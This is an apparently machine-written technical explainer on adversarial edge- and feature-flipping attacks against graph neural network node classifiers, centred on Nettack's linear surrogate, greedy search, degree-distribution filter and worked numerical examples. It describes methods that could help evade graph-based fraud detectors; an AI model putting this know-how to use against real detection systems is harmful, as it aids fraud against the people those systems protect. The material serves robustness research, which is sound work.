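# Edge-flipping evasion attacks on graph neural network node classifiers

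## Node classifiers and what an attacker may change

A graph consists of nodes and of edges that join pairs of nodes. Social networks, the web and the citations among scientific papers all have this form. Node classification is the task of predicting a label for every node when only a few labels are available. Graph neural networks (GNNs) do this by combining each node's features with those of the nodes around it, so their predictions depend on the edges. An attacker can therefore change the label a GNN gives to a node by adding or deleting a few edges, without changing the trained network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from credit scoring, in which fraudsters get past the fraud detector by faking connections with several high-credit customers.

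In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) published what they describe as the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes carry features. It was hard to predict how well the attacks would work. A prediction based on many nodes might be harder to disturb than one based on a single image or document, but a change to one node also affects others, which gives an attacker more places to intervene. They showed with their algorithm, Nettack, that a few changes can be enough to alter a prediction, and researchers still use it as a benchmark.

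### How a graph convolutional network labels a node

Many of the experiments use citation networks, and Cora is a typical one. Each of its 2,708 nodes is a paper, each of its 5,429 edges is a citation, and each paper's label is one of seven topics. Each paper's features are a row of 1,433 zeros and ones that records which words of a fixed vocabulary occur in it. Two matrices represent the graph. The adjacency matrix A has a one wherever an edge joins two papers and a zero elsewhere, and the feature matrix X contains each paper's feature row.

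Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced the model that most attacks start from, the graph convolutional network or GCN. They ignored the direction of citations, which makes A symmetric, and trained on only 20 labelled papers per topic. The two-layer version is

$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat{A} X W_1)\,W_2\big), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A+I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

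Here I is the identity matrix, which adds a self-loop (an edge from a node to itself) to every node. D̃ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde d_i$ is the degree of node i (its number of edges) plus one for the self-loop. The entry of Â for two nodes i and j is $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_i \tilde d_j}$ if an edge joins them and zero otherwise.

Multiplying X by W₁ turns each paper's word entries into a shorter vector. The first multiplication by Â replaces that vector with a weighted sum of itself and the vectors of the papers one citation away. ReLU sets negative entries to zero, and W₂ turns the result into seven numbers, one per topic. The second multiplication by Â mixes each paper's seven numbers with those of its neighbours, which already contain contributions from their own neighbours. Softmax converts these mixed numbers into probabilities, and the model labels each paper with its most probable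 topic.

Training adjusts only W₁ and W₂. Â is computed directly from the graph, so a changed edge affects the output without retraining. Suppose a paper has two links, and each of its neighbours also has two. Every d̃ is then 3, and the first mixing step gives the paper one third of its own vector plus one third of each neighbour's. The attacker then links it to another paper, which has two links once the new one is counted. The new neighbour has weight $1/\sqrt{4\cdot 3}\approx 0.29$, the same as each old neighbour, while the paper's own weight falls from 0.33 to 0.25. With one flip, a paper of the attacker's choice makes up about a quarter of the mixture. If the target had a hundred links, the new neighbour would be only one of about a hundred contributions, which is partly why well-connected nodes are harder to attack.

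Mixing raises accuracy on these graphs because papers mostly cite papers on their own topic. A graph is homophilous if neighbours mostly share a label and heterophilous if they mostly do not. The gain from mixing can be large. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports an accuracy of 0.56 for a two-layer network without Â and 0.80 for a two-layer GCN. In such a case, much of the GCN's accuracy comes from the edges, which the attacker changes.

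Three other architectures recur in the experiments, and they differ from the GCN mainly in how they combine neighbours.

- The graph attention network (GAT) of Veličković, Cucurull and colleagues (2017), in *Graph Attention Networks*, replaces the fixed weights in Â with learned ones. A small trainable function scores each neighbour from the features of both nodes, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one.
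- GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, draws a fixed-size random sample of neighbours and aggregates their vectors, for instance by averaging. It then places the result beside the node's own vector, so the two stay separate until the next trained layer.
- The graph isomorphism network (GIN) of Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, adds the neighbours' vectors up and passes the sum through a small neural network. A mean retains only the proportions of different neighbours, whereas a sum can also retain how many there are.

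The same edge flip therefore affects each model differently. A GIN adds a new neighbour's vector to the sum at full weight and leaves the other terms unchanged, whereas in a GCN the new neighbour reduces the weights of the other terms. In a GAT, the neighbour's weight depends on the learned score, and GraphSAGE uses the neighbour only when it is sampled.

### The attacker's problem

The attacker starts with a graph (A, X), a model f with trained parameters θ, and a target node t whose correct label is y. The task is to find an altered graph (A′, X′) on which the model mislabels t. Success depends on the classification margin, the score of the correct class minus the best score of any other class:

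$$M_t(A',X') = Z'_{t,y} - \max_{c\neq y} Z'_{t,c}, \qquad Z' = f_\theta(A',X').$$

If the correct topic has probability 0.6 and the most probable wrong topic has 0.3, the margin is 0.3. The classifier mislabels the node when the margin is negative. Some papers compute the margin from the logarithms of the probabilities or from the raw scores before the softmax. This changes its size but not its sign, because all three rank the classes the same way.

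A budget Δ limits the changes. Zügner and colleagues count every altered edge and every altered feature entry as one:

$$\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}| + \sum_{u,i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}| \le \Delta.$$

The condition u < v ensures that each undirected edge counts only once, even though it occupies two entries of A. Within this limit, the attacker looks for the A′ and X′ that minimize the margin, with θ fixed.

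An attacker cannot check every possible set of edge flips. Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of nodes, each a possible flip, so there are about 5.5 × 10³⁰ ways to choose five. Even an attacker who changes only the target's own edges has 2,707 candidates and about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ sets of five. The attacker also cannot directly follow a gradient in small steps, as with the pixels of an image, because an edge is either present or absent. Attack algorithms differ mainly in how they deal with these two problems.

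A budget alone also treats all flips as equally easy, but an attacker probably controls some accounts or pages and has no access to others. Zügner and colleagues therefore add a set of attacker nodes and require every change to involve at least one of them. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node, and the attacker changes the target's own edges or features. In an influencer attack, the target is outside the set, and the attacker changes only the edges or features of other nodes. They give the example of a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts to change the prediction for an account he doesn't control.

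### Reaching the target from two steps away

Influencer attacks are possible because the GCN multiplies by Â twice. Written out for the target alone, with $x_w$ for the feature row of node w, the formula is

$$Z_t = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{u} \hat{A}_{tu}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{w}\hat{A}_{uw}\,x_w W_1\Big) W_2\Big).$$

The outer sum runs over the target and its neighbours, because Â is zero everywhere else. For each of these nodes u, the inner sum runs over u and its neighbours. The words of a paper two citations away therefore affect the target's score through the paper in between, but the words of a paper three citations away do not.

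An attacker who cannot modify the target directly can therefore still affect its classification in several ways. Linking one of the target's neighbours to a paper on another topic changes that neighbour's hidden vector, which is part of the target's sum. Altering a word in a paper two steps away has a similar effect. Adding an edge between a paper two steps away and a remote paper also has a slight effect. The remote paper's words do not enter the sum, but the edge raises the nearer paper's degree and so lowers its weight in Â. Direct changes reach further than the two-step rule may suggest, because a new edge can connect the target to any paper. That paper becomes a neighbour, and its own neighbours come within two steps.

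A GCN with k layers draws on nodes up to k steps away, as Kipf and Welling note, and Veličković and colleagues give the same bound for GAT. In a shallow network on a sparse graph, most nodes therefore have no influence on a given prediction, and attack algorithms use this to save computation.

### Timing, scope and knowledge

An evasion attack alters the graph after training, while a poisoning attack alters it beforehand, so the model is trained on bad data. Jin and colleagues describe both with one formula, in which the attacker minimizes an attack loss on the altered graph, with parameters that minimize the training loss on a graph G′. G′ is the clean graph in an evasion attack and the altered graph in a poisoning attack. Poisoning is harder to compute because every candidate change also changes the parameters that training would produce.

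The same flips produce different misclassification rates in the evasion and poisoning settings. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, re-evaluated seven attacks on six graphs and scored each altered graph twice, first with the trained model (evasion) and then after retraining (poisoning). When Nettack made one flip per target, the misclassification rate among attacked nodes, averaged over three homophilous graphs and four architectures, was 27.8% under evasion and 32.5% under poisoning. Poisoning results are therefore a poor estimate of evasion results, even for the same attack algorithm.

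Attacks also differ in how many nodes they target. A local attack uses its whole budget on one node. A global attack spreads its budget over many nodes to lower the model's overall accuracy. Global budgets are usually a percentage of the graph's edges. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) attack the citation network PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes, with a budget of 1% of its edges, or about 443 flips. A global attacker must therefore also decide which nodes are worth attacking. Jin and colleagues call local attacks "targeted" and global ones "untargeted", and both pairs of terms are common.

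Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the victim model, the classifier under attack:

- In a white-box attack, the attacker has everything, including the trained parameters. Few real attackers would. Geisler and colleagues study this case because it shows how the model behaves under the worst possible changes, which is what a defender needs to find out.
- In a gray-box attack, the attacker has the graph and the training labels but no access to the model. The usual course is to train a surrogate model on the same data, attack the surrogate, and hope that the flips transfer, meaning that they also work on the victim.
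- In a black-box attack, the attacker has neither the parameters nor the training labels. What remains is at most part of the data and the victim's answers to queries.

Papers use these names inconsistently. *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022) takes its setting from the Graph Robustness Benchmark, an earlier test suite, and calls it black-box. But that setting allows the attacker to access the graph and training labels and train a surrogate model with them, which makes it gray-box under the definitions above.

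### Whether a fixed model is a realistic assumption

Zügner and colleagues called evasion attacks on node classifiers, which keep the model's parameters static, "not realistic" in the transductive setting that researchers normally use. In that setting, the training algorithm receives the entire graph, including the unlabelled test nodes, and the model then predicts labels for those same nodes. Any change to the graph is therefore present when training begins, so the owner has to train the model on the manipulated data. Zügner and colleagues designed Nettack with poisoning in mind and mention evasion as a simpler variant.

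The objection is sound for a citation archive that somebody labels once, but it has much less force for a running service. Hamilton and colleagues built GraphSAGE for production systems whose graphs keep growing and which constantly receive unseen nodes, such as new Reddit posts or new YouTube users and videos. Methods that need further training before they can handle a new node require too much computation there. GraphSAGE instead applies its trained functions to new nodes with the parameters fixed, which is called the inductive setting. GAT can also run on graphs that were absent from training. If an account on such a service adds three links today, the parameters that produce its new label may date from last month, which is the situation an evasion attack assumes. Geisler and colleagues add that GNNs already run in many Internet-scale applications. None of this shows how often operators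 retrain, so we don't know how long a successful flip would keep working.

*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* (2023) points out that a classifier can pass a transductive robustness test by memorizing its predictions. The defender has the clean graph and all its test nodes during training, and could store the predictions for that graph and return them however the graph is later changed. This classifier would be perfectly robust without losing accuracy, but only because it ignores every change. Memorization fails in a fully inductive test because the test nodes are new.

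*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) describes the more realistic setting, in which the defender trains on a clean subgraph and the adversary perturbs the rest as it arrives, but its experiments follow earlier work and use the transductive setting. *EvA* (2025), which presents an evolutionary search attack, argues that the transductive setting gives a false sense of robustness and reports transductive results only as a supplement. The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues is entirely transductive.

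The memorization argument mostly weakens claims of robustness, so transductive tests are more trustworthy evidence that an attack works than that a defence does. A defended model that stays accurate under attack in a transductive test may have benefited from training on the clean graph. But when a plain GCN mislabels a node after one flip, it has not memorized the answer, and the failure is real.

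### The usual test graphs

Much of the evidence comes from six graphs. Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are homophilous citation networks. Chameleon and Squirrel are heterophilous networks, each made up of Wikipedia pages on a particular subject, joined by mutual hyperlinks. OGB-arXiv is a larger citation network of computer-science papers. The counts for the first three come from Kipf and Welling, and those for the rest from Ngo and colleagues.

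| Graph | Type | Nodes | Edges | Classes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | homophilous | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 |
| Citeseer | homophilous | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 |
| PubMed | homophilous | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 |
| Chameleon | heterophilous | 2,277 | 36,101 | 5 |
| Squirrel | heterophilous | 5,201 | 217,073 | 5 |
| OGB-arXiv | large citation network | 169,343 | 1,166,243 | 40 |

Cora has two edges per node and Squirrel has about 42, so a budget of five flips can exceed the number of citations for a typical Cora paper but is a small fraction of a typical Squirrel page's links.

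Two papers that name the same graph may also have used different data. Ngo and colleagues list 5,069 edges for Cora and 3,668 for Citeseer, with the same numbers of nodes as in the table. Zügner and colleagues keep only the largest connected component, which is the largest group of nodes linked by paths of edges. Their Citeseer has 2,110 nodes and 3,757 edges, and they replace Cora with a variant called Cora-ML, which has 2,810 nodes and 7,981 edges. Their part of Citeseer has more edges than the whole of Citeseer in the 2026 benchmark, so the two versions cannot come from the same list of citations. Theirs has 1.8 edges per node, compared with 1.1 in the benchmark. Sparsely connected nodes are easier to attack, so success rates on the two versions are not directly comparable.

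## Nettack: greedy search on a linearized model

*Adversarial Attacks on Classification Models for Graphs* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018, a preprint later retitled) describes Nettack, which chooses one flip at a time and computes the exact effect of each flip instead of following a gradient. Doing this for thousands of candidates would be slow on a real GCN, so the attacker works on a simpler model.

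### Removing the ReLU

The two-layer GCN computes softmax(Â ReLU(ÂXW₁)W₂). Zügner and colleagues remove the ReLU. Nothing then separates the two multiplications by Â, or the two weight matrices, and the expression collapses to

$$Z' = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}\,\hat{A}XW_1\,W_2\big) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\hat{A}^2 X W\big), \qquad W = W_1W_2.$$

This is the surrogate model. On Cora, W has 1,433 rows (one per word) and seven columns (one per topic). The attacker learns W directly by training the linear model on the clean graph, without needing the victim's W₁ and W₂. In the 2018 experiments, the surrogate was trained on the labels of 10% of the nodes, and the labels of another 10% were used to decide when to stop training.

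W then stays fixed while the attacker alters the graph. In a poisoning attack this is an approximation, since retraining on the altered graph would change the weights. Zügner and colleagues accept it in a 2019 summary of the work because it makes the problem easier to optimize. Nettack fits evasion attacks better because the victim's parameters stay fixed in them, so this approximation isn't needed.

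The softmax can go too. The logarithm of a class's probability is its raw score minus a normalizing term, and that term is the same for every class of a given node. It therefore cancels when the attacker subtracts one class's log-probability from another's. What remains is the surrogate loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max_{c\neq c_{\mathrm{old}}}\,[\hat{A}^2XW]_{t,c} - [\hat{A}^2XW]_{t,c_{\mathrm{old}}},$$

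where $c_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the class that the attacker wants to move the target t away from, either its correct label or the model's prediction on the clean graph. With the correct label, the loss is the classification margin with its sign reversed. Nettack looks for the flips that make the loss as large as possible, and a positive loss means that the surrogate mislabels the target.

### Scoring an edge flip exactly

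An edge flip changes neither the words in X nor the weights in W, so the attacker computes their product C = XW once and reuses it throughout the search over edges. Each row of C contains the class scores that one node's own words would give it. The target's scores are a weighted sum of these rows, with weights from row t of Â². To calculate a flip's effect on those scores, the attacker only has to work out how row t of Â² changes.

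For feature flips the roles are reversed: Â² is constant and C changes, which makes scoring simpler still.

The entries of the row have a simple form. Write $\tilde a_{uv}$ for the entries of A + I, so that $\tilde a_{uv}$ is one if an edge joins u and v or if u and v are the same node. Then

$$[\hat{A}^2]_{tv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_t\,\tilde d_v}}\sum_k \frac{\tilde a_{tk}\,\tilde a_{kv}}{\tilde d_k}.$$

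Each nonzero term in the sum corresponds to a two-step route from t to v through a middle node k. The self-loops allow a route to stay in place for a step, so t and its direct neighbours also receive weight. The entry is zero for every node more than two steps from t.

Suppose that the attacker flips the edge between nodes m and n. Only those two nodes change degree, and only the routes that pass through m or n as the middle node can appear, disappear or change in value. All other terms in the sum are the same as before. The attacker can therefore correct the old entry instead of adding up all the routes again:

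$$[\hat{A}'^2]_{tv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d'_t\,\tilde d'_v}}\left(\sqrt{\tilde d_t\,\tilde d_v}\,[\hat{A}^2]_{tv} - \sum_{k\in\{m,n\}}\frac{\tilde a_{tk}\,\tilde a_{kv}}{\tilde d_k} + \sum_{k\in\{m,n\}}\frac{\tilde a'_{tk}\,\tilde a'_{kv}}{\tilde d'_k}\right).$$

Primes mark values after the flip. The first term in the brackets recovers the old sum by undoing the old normalization. The next two terms replace the old routes through m and n with the new ones, and the factor in front applies the new normalization. Zügner and colleagues prove an equivalent formula that lists the self-loop terms separately. Each entry takes constant work regardless of how many neighbours the nodes have, and few entries need correcting because most of the row is zero.

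Nettack uses gradients for feature flips, but for edge flips it computes the loss that the surrogate would have after the flip. Ngo and colleagues' description of it as a gradient-based attack is therefore accurate only for feature flips. A gradient gives the slope of the loss at an edge entry's current value, so an attacker who relies on it has to assume that the slope stays constant between zero and one. In the slides for their conference talk, Zügner and colleagues say they prefer the simpler model because it allows the exact calculation.

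### The greedy loop and its cost

With a cheap score available, the algorithm is short:

1. List every flip that involves at least one attacker node and passes the filter described below.
2. For each flip on the list, compute the surrogate loss that the graph would have after it.
3. Apply the flip with the highest loss. If feature changes are allowed, the best edge flip competes with the best feature flip, and the higher loss wins.
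4. Repeat from the altered graph until the budget Δ is spent.

The loop continues after the target is misclassified, using any remaining flips to make the surrogate more confident in the wrong label. This is useful if the victim differs from the surrogate. The budget in a Nettack experiment is therefore not the number of flips the attack needed.

Zügner and colleagues give the running time as

$$O\big(\Delta\cdot|\mathcal{A}|\cdot(N\cdot th_t + D)\big).$$

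Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of attacker nodes, N the number of nodes in the graph, $th_t$ the number of nodes within two steps of the target, and D the number of features. In each of the Δ rounds, each attacker node has at most N possible edge flips, and each flip requires updating the target's two-step neighbourhood. Each of the D possible feature changes per attacker node takes constant time.

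On Cora, a direct attacker with five flips scores about 2,707 candidates in each round, or 13,535 in total, whereas an exhaustive search would score 1.2 × 10¹⁵ sets of five. If 40 nodes lie within two steps of the target, one round takes about 110,000 elementary updates. An attacker who instead recomputed the full matrix Â² for every candidate would compute its 7.3 million entries 2,707 times per round. An influencer attack with five attacker nodes takes about five times as much computation as a direct one.

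The computation per round still grows with the size of the whole graph, because every node is a possible new neighbour. On OGB-arXiv, a direct attacker has 169,342 candidates per round. Later attacks such as SGA reduce the computation by searching only a small subgraph around the target.

### The filter on candidate flips

A small budget doesn't guarantee that an attack is hard to notice. Zügner and colleagues therefore also require the altered graph to have nearly the same degree distribution, meaning the proportions of nodes with one edge, two edges and so on. In many real networks this distribution resembles a power law, in which the share of nodes with degree d is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$. The filter fits an exponent α to the clean graph, another to the altered graph, and a third to the degrees of both pooled together. It then compares how well one shared power law explains the degrees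 with how well two separate ones do:

$$\Lambda = -2\,\ell(D_{\mathrm{pooled}}) + 2\big[\ell(D_{\mathrm{clean}})+\ell(D_{\mathrm{altered}})\big],$$

$$\ell(D) = |D|\log\alpha + |D|\,\alpha\log d_{\min} - (\alpha+1)\sum_{d\in D}\log d.$$

D is the list of degrees that are at least $d_{\min}$. The conference paper has a plus sign before the last term of ℓ, which Zügner and colleagues correct to a minus on the paper's web page. GreatX, a library that reimplements Nettack, has the minus in the version of the test that its Nettack implementation uses, but still has the plus in a second version.

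A flip stays on the list only if it would leave Λ below about 0.004. The test takes constant time per candidate because a flip changes just two degrees. The clean and altered graphs share all but a few edges, so Λ starts at zero and grows only as changes accumulate. This makes the threshold much less strict than it would be for two independent samples of degrees from the same power law, where Λ would exceed it 95% of the time. The test considers only degrees, so a link between two papers on unrelated topics passes as easily as one between two papers on the same topic, provided that the degrees are the same.

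By default, GreatX adds its own rule that excludes any deletion that would leave a node with no edges. This rule can determine whether an attack succeeds, as a small example shows.

### A worked example with four nodes

Suppose a graph has four nodes, t, a, y and z (y is a node here, not a label), and two edges, t–a and y–z. There are two classes, and each node's score difference is its score in C for the target t's correct class minus its score for the other class. Suppose this difference is +1 for t and a, and −1 for y and z. The margin of t is then the sum of these differences, weighted by row t of Â².

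Every node has one edge and a self-loop, so every d̃ is 2 and each nonzero entry of Â is 1/2. Row t of Â² gives weight 1/2 to t, 1/2 to a and nothing to the others, and the margin is 1. The attacker may change only the edges of t and has a budget of two flips. The filter is set aside. These are the weights and margins for each choice:

| Graph | t | a | y | z | Margin of t |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
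| Clean | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| First flip: delete t–a | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 |
| First flip: insert t–z | 0.389 | 0.340 | 0.136 | 0.222 | 0.371 |
| Second flip, after t–z: insert t–y | 0.354 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0.090 |
| Second flip, after t–z: delete t–a | 0.417 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.340 | −0.090 |

The first entry for the insertion of t–z illustrates the update. Before the flip, the weight of t on itself is 1/2, and multiplying by √(2·2) gives a sum of 1. The route that stays at t contributed 1/2 to this sum, but now contributes 1/3 because the flip raises d̃ for t from 2 to 3. The flip also adds a route from t to z and back, which contributes 1/3. The corrected sum is 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 7/6, and dividing by √(3·3) gives 7/18, or 0.389.

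Deleting t–a as the first flip would isolate t but leave its margin unchanged, because t and a have the same scores. Inserting t–z lowers the margin to 0.371, so Nettack chooses it. (Inserting t–y would lower the margin equally, since y and z are interchangeable at this point.) The new edge also gives weight to y, which is now two steps from t.

In the second round, the attacker can also link t to y, which lowers the margin to 0.090, or delete t–a, which lowers it to −0.090. Reversing the first flip would only restore the margin of 1. Nettack deletes t–a, and the surrogate mislabels t after two flips. This deletion would not have reduced the margin in the first round, but now it reduces it by 0.461, because it removes the 0.340 of weight that a gave to the correct class and raises the weight of z from 0.222 to 0.340. Nettack therefore has to rescore every candidate after each flip instead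 of ranking them once and taking the top Δ.

Under GreatX's extra rule, the attacker could not delete t–a, since a has no other edge. The only useful flips left would be t–z and t–y, and making both would still leave the margin at 0.090. A direct attack on t would therefore fail at any budget.

The same graph also shows why influencer attacks are weaker. Suppose the attacker controls a instead of t. Linking a to z puts z two steps from t, with a weight of 0.136 instead of the 0.222 it has as a direct neighbour, and the margin falls only to 0.621. Linking a to y as well lowers the margin to 0.436, after which no useful flips remain. The words of y and z reach t only through a, so each node has a weight of about 0.10. Cutting the link between a and t would isolate t again and raise the margin to 1.

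### Results on a fixed GCN

Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack against a GCN with fixed parameters on the Cora-ML citation network. They set the budget Δ to the target's degree plus two. Direct attacks made the margin negative for almost every target, so the GCN misclassified those nodes. Influencer attacks with the same budget succeeded less often.

They plot the fixed-model results as individual margins and give percentages only for poisoning, where they retrained the GCN on each altered graph. The retrained GCN labelled 90% of the targets correctly on clean data, 1% after direct attacks and 67% after influencer attacks. The 2019 summary by Zügner and colleagues gives 64% for influencer attacks. The poisoning percentages cannot be used for the fixed model, but in both settings direct attacks defeat nearly all targets and influencer attacks defeat a minority.

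The budget of degree plus two flips is generous for a direct attack, because the attacker can delete all of the target's edges and still add two of their choice. Given how much a GCN depends on neighbours, it would be surprising if many nodes were still classified correctly after that. The result therefore shows that Nettack finds effective flips when the attacker controls the target's whole neighbourhood, but it is weaker evidence of how well the attack works with only one or two flips.

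The average budget depends on which version of Cora-ML Zügner and colleagues used, and their paper and conference slides give different figures. The graph in the paper has an average degree of 5.7. The slides list 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, which gives an average degree of 4.1. An average node would have a budget of about eight flips on the first version and six on the second.

The choice of targets also affects the results. For each of five random data splits, the Nettack experiments targeted 40 nodes that the surrogate had classified correctly: the 10 with the highest margins, the 10 with the lowest (those closest to being misclassified), and 20 chosen at random. Ngo and colleagues object that this selection, which most later studies copied, may contain too few high-degree nodes, which are harder to attack. Their benchmark uses 50 targets per run, including the 10 correctly classified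 nodes with the highest degree.

For influencer attacks, Zügner and colleagues chose five attacker nodes at random from the target's neighbourhood. This is a reasonable test, since a real attacker might not be able to choose the nodes either, but it isn't the strongest one. GreatX instead picks the five neighbours that most help keep the target in the correct class, measured by how far the target's margin would fall if the edge between them were removed. An influencer result from GreatX is therefore not a replication of the 2018 result, even though both attacks are called Nettack.

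#### Attacks with part of the graph

The surrogate computes the target's scores from nearby nodes alone, so an attacker might not need the full graph. Zügner and colleagues tested this by giving Nettack a subgraph built outwards from the target, starting with its neighbours, then adding nodes two steps away, and so on. They trained the surrogate on the subgraph alone, then applied the resulting flips to the full graph. A direct attack still worked well when the subgraph contained 10% of the nodes, although it needed more flips than with the full graph. An influencer attack needed 75% of the graph and more flips than a direct attack.

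The GCN in this experiment was retrained on the full altered graph, so the exact figures apply to poisoning. But the reason a small subgraph is enough for a direct attack also applies to a fixed model. The attacker needs only a few nodes whose words are typical of another class, and even a tenth of a citation network contains plenty of them.

### Flips that work only in combination

Each round of Nettack finds the best single flip on the surrogate, but several rounds may not find the best set of flips, because the best first flip may not belong to the best pair. In the four-node example, Nettack did find the pair of flips that gives the lowest margin, t–z and t–a, but only because the insertion was useful by itself, so it came first and made the deletion useful.

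The greedy search's first choice can lead it the wrong way, and a graph with three classes is enough to show this. Suppose the target t belongs to class 1 and has one neighbour, a, while three other nodes, p, q and r, have no edges. For each node, we use two differences from C, the class 1 score minus the class 2 score and the class 1 score minus the class 3 score. These are 2 and 6 for both t and a, so class 2 is much the closer rival. They are −1 and 0 for p, which leans slightly towards class 2, and 0 and −10 for both q and r, which lean strongly towards class 3. The target's lead over each rival class is a weighted sum of the corresponding differences across the nodes, and its margin is the smaller of the two leads.

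| Flips | Lead over class 2 | Lead over class 3 | Margin of t |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.00 | 6.00 | 2.00 |
| Insert t–p | 1.23 | 4.71 | 1.23 |
| Insert t–q | 1.57 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Insert t–p, insert t–q | 1.14 | 1.56 | 1.14 |
| Insert t–p, delete t–a | 0.50 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| Insert t–q, insert t–r | 1.41 | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| Insert t–q, delete t–a | 1.00 | −2.00 | −2.00 |

Nettack starts with t–p, because 1.23 is lower than 1.31. Its best second flip is to delete t–a, which leaves the target's classification unchanged, with a margin of 0.50. An attacker who started with t–q would have succeeded with two flips, either by adding t–r or by deleting t–a. Nettack misses this because its loss includes only the strongest wrong class. Linking t to q removes most of t's lead over class 3, but little of that progress appears in the loss while class 3 is still far behind.

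Greedy search needs one more flip than necessary here. If the budget were three, Nettack would next insert t–q and reach a margin of −0.74. Greedy search can thus overstate the number of flips that a node withstands, so a node that survives Nettack is not necessarily robust, even if the victim is the surrogate. However, anyone can confirm a successful attack by running the model once on the altered graph.

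For pairs of flips, it would be easy to measure how often this happens on real graphs. A direct attacker on Cora has 3,662,571 possible pairs, few enough to score every one on the surrogate and compare the best with Nettack's choice. Checking every set of five flips is infeasible, and Zügner and colleagues describe the exact problem as intractable.

### What the linear model leaves out

Nettack's scores are exact for the linear surrogate, but the victim GCN has a ReLU, so the two models differ whenever a hidden value is negative. Suppose that a flip changes one hidden value of the target's neighbour from −0.1 to −0.6, and that this value has a weight of 2 for the correct class. In the linear model, the neighbour's contribution to that class falls by 1.0. In the GCN, it doesn't change, because the ReLU sets the value to zero both before and after the flip. Nettack may therefore use a flip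 that has no such effect on the victim. It may also underrate a useful flip, when a positive and a negative effect cancel in the linear model but the ReLU removes one of them in the GCN.

If all the hidden values involved stay positive, the ReLU has no effect and the GCN behaves exactly like Â²XW with W = W₁W₂. Even then, the surrogate would differ from the victim because the attacker trained the surrogate's W separately. An attacker who has the victim's parameters could avoid the errors from both linearization and separate training by running the victim on the most promising candidates before choosing one. Nettack does not do this because it assumes no access to the victim.

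Tests with a budget of one flip give some idea of how much linearization weakens the attack, because they don't involve greedy search. Nettack scores every permitted flip and applies the best, so any failure must come from the surrogate, the filter or the robustness of the target. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, one flip by Nettack caused a fixed GCN to misclassify 29.6% of the targets on Cora and 28.1% on Citeseer. PR-BCD, a gradient-based attack that also used a surrogate here, achieved 32.1% and 34.5%. So, at least on Citeseer, Nettack probably chose the wrong flip for some targets that a different single flip could have caused the GCN to misclassify.

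The evidence for a real gap is weak, however. The spread that Ngo and colleagues report for these rates appears to be between 4 and 7 percentage points, which is more than the difference on Cora and about the same as the difference on Citeseer. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the ReLU, since the two attacks differ in their search methods and constraints as well as their surrogates. But it does show that a linear model from 2018 still selects single flips about as well as a newer method on Cora, and more than twice as well as a simple baseline that picks edges by degree and features, which reached 13.2%.

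## Flipping node features

The attacker can also flip node features. On Cora, this means adding a word to a paper or deleting one. Each feature flip uses one unit of the budget Δ, the same as an edge flip.

### Scoring a word

The surrogate's class scores for the target t are row t of Â²XW. Suppose that the attacker fixes one rival class c, the wrong class that currently has the highest score. The surrogate loss for that rival is

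$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_u [\hat{A}^2]_{tu}\sum_i X_{ui}\,\big(W_{ic}-W_{i c_{\mathrm{old}}}\big).$$

No feature entry is squared or multiplied by another, so the loss is linear in X. Changing $X_{ui}$ from zero to one therefore raises the loss by exactly

$$\Upsilon_{ui} = [\hat{A}^2]_{tu}\,\big(W_{ic}-W_{i c_{\mathrm{old}}}\big),$$

and changing it from one to zero lowers the loss by the same amount. This is the gradient that Zügner and colleagues use for feature flips, and here it involves no approximation. Nettack adds a word where Υ is positive, deletes one where Υ is negative, and prefers the entry with the largest absolute value. Edge flips have no such shortcut because they also change the node degrees.

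The first factor of Υ is the weight that t gives to node u. The second measures how strongly word i favours the rival class over the correct one. It doesn't depend on u, so the most useful word to add is the same for every node that lacks it. The attacker can add it to any node within two steps of the target.

With the link t–z in place, the earlier four-node graph has edges t–a, t–z and y–z, and the margin of t is 0.371. Suppose that word i favours the rival class by 0.8 and word j favours the correct class by 0.5. The table shows how much each flip would lower the margin, whether it adds i to a node that lacks it or removes j from a node that contains it.

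| Node | Weight for t | Add word i | Delete word j |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| t | 0.389 | 0.311 | 0.194 |
| a | 0.340 | 0.272 | 0.170 |
| z | 0.222 | 0.178 | 0.111 |
| y | 0.136 | 0.109 | 0.068 |

An attacker who controls only node a can add word i to it, which lowers the margin of t to 0.099, and then delete word j, which lowers the margin to −0.071. The surrogate now mislabels t, although t's own words and edges are unchanged.

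The target's own words usually have the largest weight, but a neighbour's words can have a larger one. Suppose t has ten neighbours, no two of which are linked. Nine of them have 99 edges each, and the tenth is linked only to t. Row t of Â² then gives t a weight of 0.062 and the tenth neighbour a weight of 0.126, so a word in that neighbour counts about twice as much as the same word in t.

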